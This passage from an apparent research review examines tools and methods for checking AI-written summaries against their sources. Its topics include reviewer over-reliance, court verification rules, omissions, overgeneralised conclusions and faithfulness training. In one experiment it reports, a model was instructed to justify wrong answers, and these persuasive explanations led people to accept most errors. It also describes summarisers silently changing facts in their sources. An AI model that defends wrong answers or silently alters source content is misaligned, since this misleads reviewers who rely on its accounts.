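| Help available | Seconds per answer | Answers accepted (%) | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
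| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5 | 91 | 74 |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 64.7 | 84 | 81 |
| Explanation | 25.4 | 86.5 | 98 | 40 |

The last two columns are estimates from the published averages. With 30% of answers wrong, the share of wrong answers caught is

$$c = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{acceptance}}{0.6}$$

Accuracy was 85.7% with the full article, 83.1% with the paragraphs and 80.8% with the explanation. These differences could be due to chance, and people were about equally confident in all three groups. But the explanation group caught only about half as many wrong answers as the other two. Overall accuracy doesn't show this because most answers were right, so people who accepted nearly everything scored well.

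The kind of help people received made no significant difference to their accuracy on simple facts, such as the location. But they did significantly better on lists and short summaries with the full article than with the explanation. People reviewing summaries may have the same difficulty with explanations, since many claims in a summary condense several sentences of the source.

The experiment put explanations at a disadvantage, however. Irons and colleagues told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes objected. Participants believed that a different AI was checking the answers and would explain why it thought each one was correct or incorrect. A real checker would reject many of the wrong answers. The 40% therefore applies mainly to errors that a checker has missed and then defended, not to errors in general.

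GenAudit doesn't write explanations. If it finds no error in a claim, it leaves the claim unmarked, which is probably less persuasive than an argument in the claim's favour. Tools that give reasons for their changes, such as Vectara's corrector, may make a reviewer more likely to accept a wrong edit.

### Evidence from fact-checking

Other experiments have asked people to judge whether claims are true in the world. This is less like reviewing a summary, because no single source document settles the question and people bring their own beliefs about the news.

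Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 crowdworkers check claims with either a search engine or a language model's explanations. Those who read the explanations were faster and about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on the model when its explanation was wrong. Having the model argue both for and against each claim reduced this over-reliance, though people still did no better than with a search engine. Adding explanations to search results did not help.

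In a preregistered experiment published in PNAS in December 2024, DeVerna and colleagues showed people a language model's verdicts on political headlines. The model identified 90% of the false headlines, but its verdicts didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. People believed true headlines less when the model wrongly labeled them false, and believed false headlines more when the model's verdict was uncertain.

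In *Beyond Transparency*, Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of explanation on 406 people, including journalists. Participants found the explanations useful and clear, but did not consistently perform better with them and sometimes became overconfident. A team choosing a tool would therefore learn more by planting errors and counting how many its reviewers catch than by asking them what they think of the explanations.

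### Getting worse at checking without help

Regular use of an AI checker may also make people worse at checking on their own. *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* (Conner-Simons) describes an MIT Media Lab study that followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged news headlines with pictures. They were 21% more accurate with a chatbot's help. But when they judged new items without it in the fourth week, their accuracy was 15 percentage points lower than before the study. About a quarter of them felt they were improving even as their results got worse.

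The study used only about 50 items, which may have varied in difficulty, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Judging whether a news picture is genuine also takes different skills from comparing a sentence with a document. Reviewers of summaries can always go back to the source, and they can presumably recover the habit of reading it closely. Still, the result is a reason to have reviewers occasionally check summaries without the tool, which would also show whether their unaided recall is falling.

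People later did better on their own if the chatbot had asked them guiding questions, although this slowed them down at the time. Direct answers were more likely to make them dependent on it. A correction tool could similarly ask "Which sentence gives the date of the arrest?" before it suggests deleting the date, but whether this would help with summaries is untested.

### How to arrange the review

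Several design choices could make a reviewer less likely to follow the tool blindly. The experiments are relevant to some of them, but none has been fully tested on summaries.

Showing reviewers the evidence before the tool's verdict has the most support, though all of it is indirect. Irons and colleagues found that people caught about twice as many wrong answers with paragraphs from the source as with an explanation, but they didn't test showing the paragraphs first and a verdict afterwards. GenAudit shows its edits and evidence together, so a reviewer sees the verdict straight away.

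At the speeds in the table, checking 100 claims would take about 55 minutes with paragraphs and 42 with explanations, and the extra time seems acceptable. People who saw only three paragraphs rejected about 16% of the right answers, perhaps because the paragraphs didn't contain enough to confirm them, so the full source should also be easy to open. For a deletion, the tool should search for passages that resemble the original claim, since GenAudit's own evidence covers only the text that remains after the edit.

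Reviewers should have to accept or reject every suggested edit, but that alone doesn't ensure they catch errors. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, participants had to judge every answer and rate their confidence, and the group given explanations still missed most of the wrong answers. GenAudit has buttons for accepting and rejecting edits, but its user study tested the edits and highlighted evidence together, so the effect of the buttons is unknown.

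A team can check whether a reviewer accepts too many edits by comparing the reviewer's acceptance rate with the share of edits that are right. Irons and colleagues made this comparison for answers, 70% of which were right, and found that the explanation group accepted too many, at 86.5%. If an audit finds that 60 of every 100 edits are right and a reviewer accepts 90, at least 30 of the accepted edits are wrong. A reviewer who accepts exactly 60 may still have accepted some wrong ones, so a matching rate doesn't prove that the review is careful.

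Disagreement between checkers is a warning sign, so it makes sense for people to review disputed claims first. When two checkers both accept a claim, that can be fairly strong evidence that it is supported. In the test of GauntletScore by Hobbs and Hinson, its two fast models both confidently accepted 5,911 claims, and human labels marked 98.7% of these as supported. The other 74 were among the 6,488 unsupported claims in the whole test.

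A reviewer could leave such claims until last, but that would help only a little here because the two models agreed in this way on just a fifth of all claims. The order matters only if the reviewer might run out of time or attention. Hobbs and Hinson measured the models' accuracy but didn't test whether people find more errors when they see the disputed claims first.

**The unmarked text also needs review.** A reviewer who looks only at GenAudit's marks can't catch more than about 40% of the wrong words. Zouhar and colleagues tested whether translators still notice unmarked errors, but the planted errors were too obvious to settle the question. As a precaution, the reviewer could read the whole summary against the source before seeing the edits. Someone could also plant a subtle error in the unmarked text of an occasional summary and record whether the reviewer finds it. Someone then has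 to remove any planted errors the reviewer misses.

False alarms are a further problem. Hobbs and Hinson argue that flagging true statements wastes an expert's time and "teaches people to ignore the checker". They sell a checker designed to avoid false alarms and give no evidence that people learn to ignore one that raises them, but the claim is plausible. If so, setting a tool to flag more text could backfire, because reviewers might dismiss its correct flags along with the wrong ones. GenAudit's high-recall setting, at which about 60% of the flagged words are flagged correctly, would carry that risk.

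### Courts that require a human check

Some courts now require a person to verify AI-assisted documents. The US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit proposed such a rule in September 2026 and has since adopted it. According to its *FRAP and Local Rules* page, the court published its final rules on 20 November, and they take effect on 1 January 2027.

A US court's rule allows lawyers to use AI, but a human has to review the document before they file it. The Russian legal news agency РАПСИ describes the rule in *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), drawing on Reuters and the court's own documents. The reviewer has to make sure that every cited authority exists, that the quotations and citations are accurate, and that the cited decisions support the argument. Factual statements need support in the case record. The same duties apply to people who represent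 themselves.

Henderson (2026) reports in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* that the court's possible penalties include disregarding the affected issue, striking the document, dismissing the appeal or making the filer pay some of the other side's legal fees.

A correction tool could help with part of this work. Given a court decision and a sentence about it, the tool can look for passages that support the sentence. It can't establish that the decision exists, because it can only check the sentence against text it is given. Hobbs and Hinson mention a 2025 case in which a federal court in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers after eight of nine citations from their firm's AI tool turned out to be fictitious.

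The Fifth Circuit, in New Orleans, considered a similar special rule but dropped it in 2024 after lawyers objected that existing rules were sufficient, РАПСИ also reports. The number of cases with invented citations has fallen this year, according to Henderson, and the researcher who tracks them credits greater awareness and better models.

Other courts word the duty differently, which affects what a reviewer has to check:

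- The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Rule 1.17 Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* covers any part of a document "produced or modified by generative AI". A person responsible for the document must verify its accuracy. This would seem to include a sentence that a lawyer wrote and a tool like GenAudit then edited.
- A standing order from a federal judge in Colorado, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*, requires filers to certify that a human has reviewed any language drafted by AI, even if a human edited it later.
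- Connecticut's state courts require filers to verify citations, authorities and evidence from AI tools independently, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. A lawyer who relied only on a second AI tool's approval would probably not meet that standard.
- The Santa Clara County Superior Court, in California, requires a review for completeness as well as accuracy. A tool that checks only the claims in a summary can't tell a reviewer what the summary has left out.

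## Errors that a check against the source does not find

Suppose a short report on a migraine drug (invented for this example) contains four sentences:

> A trial compared a new migraine drug with a placebo in 400 adults. After 12 weeks, the people still taking the drug had 30% fewer migraine days than those on the placebo. A third of the people given the drug had stopped taking it because of side effects, and the researchers left them out of the results.

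Suppose a report on a drug trial opens with an average reduction of 30% among people who kept taking the drug, then says that about a third of participants stopped because they couldn't tolerate it. If a model summarises the report by copying the first two sentences and dropping the rest, the source supports everything in the summary, so even a perfect checker flags nothing. But the summary is badly misleading because it leaves out the people who stopped. If they got no benefit, the average reduction among everyone given the drug was about 20%, not 30%.

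GenAudit and similar tools start from the claims in a summary. But an omission leaves no text to inspect, as *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out.

### Missing content

In medical summaries, omissions seem to be at least as common as unsupported claims. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 unsupported claims. In a study of GPT-4's summaries of emergency visits, 47% had omissions and 42% had unsupported claims.

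Summary length can matter too. CJR's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (2025) compared four chatbots with human writers at summarising local government meetings. At about 200 words, every chatbot except Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than the humans. At about 500 words, the chatbots' summaries contained only about half the facts in the human ones. ChatGPT-4o, the most reliable of the four, consistently got fewer than 1% of its facts wrong, so a claim checker would have had almost nothing to correct in its summaries.

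Simply asking a language model whether anything is missing works badly. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with a sound note and a flawed copy. Most of the flawed copies lacked a fact, and the rest had one added or altered. Eight versions of an LLM judge scored the notes. When a fact was added or altered, the judges scored the flawed copy lower 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. When a fact was missing, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, where chance is 50%.

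In practice, a judge sees only one note, with no error-free copy for comparison. The judge design that had done best on the pairs flagged 8.3% of the notes with a missing fact and 6.5% of the error-free ones, so its flags are nearly useless. These judges had to answer without reasoning first, which may have hurt their performance. A Gemini judge caught about 20% of the omissions with few false alarms, but it too was much better at detecting added or altered text.

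### Measuring completeness

The usual method is to list the key facts in the source and count how many the summary contains. If $c_i$ is 1 when the summary contains fact $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_i$ is the importance of that fact, then

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The migraine report has perhaps five key facts: the comparison with a placebo, the 400 adults, the 30% reduction, the one-third who stopped, and their exclusion from the results. The summary contains the first three, so it scores 60% if all five count equally. If the two missing facts each count three times as much as each of the others, it scores 33%.

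Choosing those weights is the main difficulty. Two people checking whether a claim is supported work from the same claim and source. To judge whether a summary is complete, they also have to agree on what information matters, and that depends on who will read the summary and why.

Lin and colleagues had two clinicians review 250 possible omissions. At least one clinician considered 141 of them clinically meaningful, but both did so for only 71. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of the same facts, the models also agreed poorly (kappa 0.18). Agreement was higher (kappa 0.66) between two models that followed written grading rules, but this was a different pair grading other facts, so the rules may not explain the whole improvement.

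Human writers also leave things out, so their summaries are an imperfect answer key. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinicians' notes with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The average was 10.7 in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, missing facts made up 56% of all discrepancies, minor ones included. Some of these omissions were presumably sensible, since a concise note can't include everything.

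*OmitEHR* avoids part of this problem by learning from many human summaries. Lin and colleagues trained a small model on 3,500 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's record a clinician's summary would cover. For a new record, the model picks the 100 sentences most likely to matter, and an LLM checks which of them the summary leaves out.

Two clinicians then reviewed the top ten candidates for each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 24 of the 25, both confirmed at least one omission. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 when an LLM judged importance instead of the trained model. The clinicians may have been too ready to agree, because each candidate came with an AI-written explanation and none of the candidates were decoys. Nobody read the full records to look for other omissions, so the method's recall is unknown.

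Karkehabadi and colleagues tried something quite different. They change one fact in the source, for example "three quarters of primary schools" to "two thirds", and see whether a language model then finds the same summary less likely. If $\ell(S \mid X)$ is the average log-probability of the words in summary $S$ given source $X$, and $X'$ is the changed source, they calculate

$$\Delta = \ell(S \mid X) - \ell(S \mid X')$$

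A summary that includes the fact should become less likely, so $\Delta$ should be large. If the summary omits the fact, $\Delta$ should be close to zero.

On 80 pairs of meeting summaries, the simplest version of this score ranked a summary that included the fact above one that omitted it 71–78% of the time. Averaging over several replacement facts raised this to 76–83%. However, harmless rewording of the source also changed the score. After Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted that effect, the simplest version was right only 59–62% of the time. Someone also has to choose which fact to test, so the method doesn't determine which facts are important.

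### Conclusions broader than the source's

If a summary makes a broader claim than its source, the claim is strictly speaking unsupported, but a checker could easily accept it because it sounds so much like the source. For example, a summary might say "The drug reduces migraines" when the trial covered only 400 adults over 12 weeks and left out those who stopped.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for such changes in 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles by ten models. They counted a conclusion as broader if it did any of the following:

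- turned a result about particular or quantified people into a general statement, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- changed a result from the past tense to the present
- turned a description into a recommendation.

Summaries of medical abstracts by three of the newer models (DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B) had broader conclusions than the abstracts in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. One abstract reported that a vein procedure was safe and that surgeons could perform it successfully. DeepSeek's summary called the procedure "a safe and effective treatment option".

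For 100 medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in AI summaries as in summaries that specialists had written for doctors. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds compared with a plain request for a summary. Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the original articles in how often they drew broad conclusions.

Peters and Chin-Yee tested models from March 2025 and earlier, so current models may behave differently. Their definition of a broader conclusion is also strict enough to include a change from "was associated with" to "is associated with", which many readers would hardly notice. The share of summaries that would mislead someone is therefore probably lower than the share they counted.

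An LLM checker may share the summariser's bias towards sweeping claims. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that language models rated scientific conclusions, including sweeping ones, higher than laypeople or experts did. Rating a claim differs from checking it against a source, but a model that rates sweeping claims highly may also be less likely to flag them.

### Emphasis and tone

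In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four small or older models summarise 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. GPT-4o-mini labelled each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the two labels differed in about 22% of cases. For reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. Some of these differences may be noise, since a borderline text could get either of two labels.

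About 6% of the summaries resembled the beginning of the source much more than the middle. That may be fine for a news report that opens with its main point, but it distorts a review that begins with praise and ends with complaints.

AI summaries can apparently influence what readers decide. According to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, which covers the published version of the same research, 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. If summaries mostly make positive reviews more neutral, they should make people less keen to buy, so the reason for this result isn't clear. Perhaps the summaries leave out minor complaints.

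A shift in tone usually comes from which claims a summary includes and how it orders them, not from any single claim, so a reviewer has to compare the summary with the source as a whole.

### Mistakes in the source

If the migraine report gave the reduction as 30% when the real figure was 13%, a faithful summary would repeat the mistake. A tool that checks the summary against the report would accept 30%, and it would flag 13% as an error if the summary gave the correct figure.

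A source can also overstate its own findings. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used a language model to judge how strongly academic papers stated their main results. In some fields, the model usually rated the results as more strongly stated in the abstract than in the discussion section. A summary that is faithful to an abstract may therefore still exaggerate what the paper found.

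Sometimes the summariser corrects a mistake in the source without saying so. In *Harmful Factuality* (EACL 2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens. They replaced names and other details in 1,000 Wikipedia texts with plausible wrong ones. In their illustration, Confucius becomes a US philosopher of the Civil War period. They then asked several models to summarise the altered texts and checked whether each summary contained the wrong detail, the original one, both or neither.

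GPT-4o replaced the wrong detail with the original one in just over 5% of cases. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did so about half as often, and larger Llama models also made more corrections than smaller ones. A likely reason is that larger models know more facts and so recognise more mistakes. These percentages include cases where the summary didn't mention the detail, so the rate among cases where it did must be higher.

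For GPT-4o, the position of the detail made a large difference:

| Position of the altered detail | Silently corrected (%) |
|---|---|
| First quarter of the text | 11.8 |
| Middle half | 2.4 |
| Last quarter | 1.0 |

Li and colleagues suggest that models pay more attention to the beginning of a text, or that Wikipedia articles put their most important facts there. Summaries probably also mention fewer details from later in a text, which leaves less to correct. Telling the models to use only the given text roughly halved the rate of these corrections. The models are all older, and if the pattern with size holds, current models may make more of these corrections.

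A summary that silently corrects an error in its source is unfaithful, even if the correction is right. Someone reviewing a patient's record needs to know that it lists the wrong dose, and a summary that gives the correct dose hides the problem. A checker should flag the change, but when Peisakhovsky and colleagues tested GPT-4o, it often overlooked additions that happened to be true. If a tool like GenAudit does flag the correction, it will probably suggest putting the mistake back. It would be better to keep the source's figure, say that it comes from the source, and alert a person to the likely error.

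### Unsupported additions that do no harm

Some unsupported claims are useful to the reader. Bao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FaithBench*, therefore sorted the unsupported text in their 750 summaries into three categories:

- **Questionable:** people could reasonably disagree about whether the text is unsupported.
- **Benign:** the text is clearly unsupported, but general knowledge or logic backs it up, and a reader would accept or even welcome it.
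- **Unwanted:** the text contradicts the source, or is neither in the source nor true.

Whether benign additions count as errors can change which model looks best. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted text in 48% of its summaries, which put it joint third of ten models. Counting all three categories, its rate was 83% and it came seventh. (All of these rates are high because Bao and colleagues chose difficult cases.)

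The annotators, mostly specialists in this kind of error, found the categories hard to apply. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.75 for telling faithful summaries from those with unwanted text. It fell to 0.68 with benign as a third category, and to 0.58 when questionable was the third category instead and benign additions counted as faithful. Before the annotators discussed their disagreements, agreement was sometimes no better than chance.

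In the GenAudit evaluation, GPT-4 added a date to its summary of a football story, and the date was a week off. A correct date would have been harmless, and some readers would have appreciated it. A checker could not tell from the article whether the date was right, so the tool should flag even harmless-looking additions like this one and let a person decide whether to look them up.

### When deletion makes a summary worse

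A better summary of the migraine report might read: "People still taking the drug had 30% fewer migraine days, but a third had stopped because of nausea." The report mentions side effects, not nausea, so a checker would be right to flag the second half. Replacing "nausea" with "side effects" fixes the error. Deleting the whole claim instead would remove the summary's only mention of side effects and leave the reader with the same misleading result as before.

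A faithfulness score would improve after that deletion, and the drop in retention wouldn't show that the lost text was important. An editor should therefore prefer rewriting a flagged claim to deleting it when the claim limits another claim, often after a word such as "but" or "unless", or when nothing else in the summary covers the same topic. If rewriting fails, a person should decide.

### Adding a check for omissions

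Claim checkers such as GenAudit are meant to find unsupported claims, not omissions, which a user can check for separately. But readers may take "checked against the source" to mean that nothing important is missing.

Fox and colleagues also recommend separate checks. They got better results when a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. A version that checks each fact separately caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of sound notes. A version that does everything in a single prompt caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both missed most of the incomplete notes and had particular trouble when the note still mentioned the missing fact somewhere else.

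Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, combine both kinds of check in one tool for medical summaries. CARE uses red to mark unsupported sentences in the summary and blue to mark important source sentences that seem to be missing from it. A team can set a target, such as leaving no more than 15% of omissions unmarked on average, and CARE uses a set of labelled documents to pick thresholds that should meet it on similar documents. GPT-5 produced the labels, so the guarantee holds only for omissions as GPT-5 labels them. On one set of short notes, the tool missed 7% of omissions by one clinician's standard and 21% by another's.

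The check for unsupported claims flagged 88% of the sentences that clinicians had marked as unsupported across 46 documents, although most of these documents were also used to set the thresholds. The check for omissions found about 90% of those that GPT-5 had labelled, but often by marking much of the source. It marked 26% to 29% of the sentences in short documents and 62% to 72% in long ones, so it would save a reviewer little reading on long documents.

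Three clinicians also completed 75 reviews, about half of them with CARE. They highlighted 50.4% of the omissions without the tool and 60.3% with it, an improvement that could be due to chance. The second figure rises to 79.0% if it includes omissions that the tool marked but the clinicians ignored. Reviews took no longer with the tool. In an automated comparison of the edited summaries, omissions fell by a similar amount with and without CARE, so there is no sign yet that the marks led to more complete summaries.

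## Other ways to get a faithful summary, and the case for them

A correction tool works only on a finished summary. Developers can also train the summariser to make fewer unsupported claims, check its words as it writes them, build the summary from quotations, or generate several drafts and keep the best-supported sentences. They can also use the checker without the editor, or do some of the checking with ordinary code.

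### Why not just edit the summary afterwards?

Editing leaves the cause of the errors in place. If a model tends to add dates from its training data, it will add them to the next summary too, and the tool has to catch every one. Editing can also damage correct text, as it did in the cardiology audit.

Both problems get worse as summarisers improve, because a checker's precision falls with the base rate. If a share $b$ of claims is unsupported, and the checker catches a share $r$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the supported ones, its precision is

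$$\frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

The checker in the Leiden experiment caught 86% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged about 27% of supported ones. About 17% of the claims in that test were unsupported. With the same two rates and better summaries, 1,000 claims would give:

| Unsupported before checking (%) | True flags | False alarms | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.4 (Leiden test) | 149 | 224 | 40 |
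| 5 | 43 | 257 | 14 |
| 2 | 17 | 266 | 6 |
| 1 | 9 | 268 | 3 |

At a base rate of 2%, nearly all the claims an automatic editor worked on would need no correction. If it damaged one in five of those, as in the cardiology audit, it would introduce about 53 errors and fix at most 17.

The 27% may be too high for ordinary summaries, though, because Mulakkayala and colleagues measured it on answers that a detector had already flagged as suspect. Of those answers, 81% contained errors, compared with 35% in the whole test set. A checker may well raise fewer false alarms on text that looks less suspicious, but it would have to raise far fewer for half of its flags to be right when 2% of claims are unsupported. With the same recall, it could wrongly flag no more than about 1.8% of supported claims.

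### Training the summariser to be faithful

Training deals with the cause of unsupported claims and adds no extra work to each summary afterwards. Kuthpadi Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, started with something close to a correction tool. A model turned an account of a hospital stay into discharge instructions for the patient. A detector then marked unsupported medical content and the model revised it, repeating until the detector found nothing more or the process reached a fixed limit.

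The researchers then paired each first draft with its revision for training. Direct preference optimisation, a standard training method, adjusts the model to make the preferred text in each pair more likely relative to the other. The trained model writes its summary in one pass, without a detector.

Clinicians who didn't know which system had written each summary counted the errors. These are the counts for Llama 3.1 8B:

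| Method | Unsupported additions | Contradictions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Revision without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Revision with the better detector | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Preference training | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Fine-tuning on clinicians' own instructions | 50 | 7 | 57 |

Preference training halved the total number of errors by reducing unsupported additions, but the model contradicted the source as often as before. The counts are also small. The published quality ratings are all multiples of 1/40, which suggests that two clinicians rated just 20 summaries per method. A drop from 29 to 22 could easily be chance, and a drop from 29 to 15 is only fairly convincing evidence of an improvement.

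Fine-tuning on text written by clinicians almost doubled the errors, presumably because clinicians know things about a patient that aren't in the account of the hospital stay. A model that imitates them learns to add such details even when it has no source for them. Anyone who trains a summariser on their organisation's old summaries could run into the same problem.

The choice of model mattered about as much as the training. Gemma 3 4B, a smaller model, made 15 errors without training and 13 with it, although only one clinician counted its errors.

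Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, trained on individual words instead of whole summaries. Four small models wrote summaries of news articles and chat conversations, and GPT-4o marked the unfaithful phrases, which gave almost 112,000 training examples. In the most stable of the three methods they tried, unlikelihood training, the penalty for a word to which the model gives probability $p$ is

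$$-\log p \ \text{ in a faithful summary}, \qquad -\log(1-p) \ \text{ if the word is marked as unfaithful}$$

The model therefore learns to make good words likely and marked words unlikely, while the unmarked words of a bad summary have no effect. A simpler method, gradient ascent, uses $+\log p$ for the marked words. That value falls without limit as $p$ approaches zero, which is probably why giving it more weight destroyed the model's ability to write coherent text. The third method trains one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones, then adds the first set of weight changes to the original model and subtracts part of the second.

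In one conversation, Robert offers to pick up balloons and asks Pam to text him the shop's address. A model trained only on faithful summaries wrote that Robert helped "by providing the address of the store". After unlikelihood training, it wrote that he had asked for the address.

The average gains were modest. On conversations, GPT-4o's rating of Llama 3.1 8B's summaries for consistency with the source rose from 4.58 to 4.75 out of 5 with unlikelihood training and to 4.76 with the third method. GPT-4o had also labeled the training data, so the model may partly have learned to produce what GPT-4o rates highly. A separate checker, AlignScore, also showed small gains.

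Training on inserted errors is cheaper but harder to get right. In *TrueBrief* (2026), training a very small model against summaries with inserted contradictions lowered its faithfulness score from 0.73 to 0.71. Adding a low level of invented details to the mix raised the score to 0.77.

### Checking each word as the model writes it

An early mistake can lead a model to write more text that fits the mistake. In *PrefixNLI*, Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) therefore check a summary as the model writes it. An ordinary entailment classifier is designed for complete sentences, so they trained a small one to judge unfinished sentences. It counts a fragment as supported if some sensible ending would make the whole sentence supported.

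In their example, the summary so far reads "Former goalkeeper" and the most probable next word is "Jeremy", but the source calls the man Nicky. The program works like this:

1. The summariser gives each possible next word a score, called a logit, which determines the word's probability.
2. The checker reads the source and the fragment with each likely word added, and estimates the probability $p$ that the source supports the result.
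3. If $p$ is below 0.5, the program lowers the word's logit $\ell$ to

$$\ell + \lambda \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

4. The summariser chooses its next word using the new scores, and the process starts again.

With $\lambda = 1$ and $p = 0.1$, "Jeremy" would become nine times less likely relative to the words that passed. The summariser can still produce it if its original probability was much higher than theirs, so the checker can't block a word completely.

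On BBC articles, a separate checker, the 7-billion-weight MiniCheck, measured the share of supported sentences:

| Summariser | Supported without the check (%) | Supported with it (%) | Seconds without | Seconds with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 66.7 | 74.8 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Llama, 3 billion weights | 76.2 | 82.4 | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | 81.5 | 87.0 | 5.3 | 7.2 |

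For the largest model, unsupported sentences fell from 18.5% to 13%, and fluency hardly changed. An older method, which finishes the whole summary for every candidate word before checking it, took 114 seconds with the smallest model and was less effective.

The classifier's F1 was only 27 in the first third of a sentence, because a few words seldom contain enough information to judge. The check also needs the summariser's full logits, which companies that sell access to their models often don't provide. Without them, a team can't use the method unless the provider builds it in.

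*OSCAR* (Shah, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion language model, which writes by filling in blanks. The model writes eight drafts in parallel, each filling the blanks in a different random order. The program then blanks out the words where the drafts differ most and has the model fill them again, using retrieved evidence if possible. This takes about 1.3 times as long as normal writing. In question answering, it raised one model's average F1 by about six points. The method can't detect a mistake that all eight drafts share, and it doesn't carry over to ordinary language models.

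### Reading the model's internal signals

A language model's internal activity seems to contain information about its errors that is missing from its answers when it is asked about them. Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks this activity into separate features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. One feature in Llama 3.1 8B is active on unsupported numbers and times, such as "at the age of 34" when the source gives no age. Their detector, RAGLens, adds up the contributions of the most informative features.

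Llama 2 7B did no better than guessing when asked to judge whether texts were faithful. Given one faithful and one unfaithful text, a detector that used the same model's internal features identified the unfaithful one 88% of the time.

The researchers then had the model revise 450 of its own outputs. Two people judged a sample of 45 and found 32 unfaithful before revision. That fell to 28 when the model received only a general warning, and to 25 when RAGLens flagged the suspect words. All three LLM judges found smaller improvements. This method still edits the text after the model has finished writing, but it uses a different kind of checker, one that needs access to the model's internal activity and an autoencoder trained on that model.

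### Building the summary from quotations

Models can make a summary easier to check by linking each sentence to its source. Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, describes a system that creates the links before it writes the summary:

1. A language model extracts claims from each source document and copies out a quotation for each one.
2. An ordinary program looks for the quotation in the document, allowing for small copying errors, and drops the claim if it isn't there.
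3. The system merges claims that say the same thing in different documents and marks conflicts, such as "30 killed" in one report and "47 killed" in another.
4. It selects the most important and best-supported claims.
5. A language model rewrites them as a summary and ends every sentence with the identifiers of the claims it used.
6. A checker compares each sentence with the linked passages. The system repairs or drops the sentences that fail.

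Every sentence in the result has a link to a real passage, however badly the models perform, because the program deletes any sentence without one. Guan is careful to say that this doesn't guarantee that the passage supports the sentence. Annotators judged 255 claims from each of three systems, all written from groups of news articles:

| System | Claims fully supported (%) | Seconds to verify a claim |
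|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary with links to passages | 68 | 31 |
| Earlier system that selects short source passages first | 82 | 14 |
| Guan's system | 89 | 9 |

Most of the time saved came from linking to a short passage instead of a long one, and other tools could do the same. A summary with 20 claims would take three minutes to verify instead of more than ten. Writing the summary costs about eight times as much as a single call to the model and takes 65 seconds longer.

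Links also help with conflicting sources. In another test, the system reported both sides of 61% of conflicts between documents, compared with 18% for the ordinary summariser. The ordinary summariser usually gave one figure as if the sources agreed. A correction tool could accept that figure because one of the sources supports it.

Creating the links before writing the summary didn't make them much more accurate. When Guan had the same system write first and add the links afterwards, citation precision fell only from 84% to 79%, but 11% of the sentences had no link.

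Even finding the right passage can be difficult. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) had two small open models answer questions and follow each claim with the name of a document and an exact quotation from it. On medical questions, one of the models had an F1 of 49 for citing the right documents but only 24 for the right passages, even after a program matched its inexact quotations to the source. When five documents were available, 82% of citations pointed to the first two.

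A stricter version lets the model write only words that continue a real quotation. This guarantees exact quotations, but on one set of general questions the system ran out of attempts about 40% of the time and replied that it couldn't answer. Summaries may be easier, since the model can choose what to write about.

### Writing several drafts and keeping the best sentences

Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, have a model write several summaries, split them into sentences and build a new summary from the best ones. Each sentence $i$ gets a score $u_i$ that combines its relevance with a checker's estimate of whether the source supports it. If $R_{ij}$ measures how much sentences $i$ and $j$ overlap, the program looks for a set $A$ of at most $B$ sentences that maximises

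$$\sum_{i \in A} u_i - \alpha \sum_{\substack{i,j \in A \\ i<j}} R_{ij}$$

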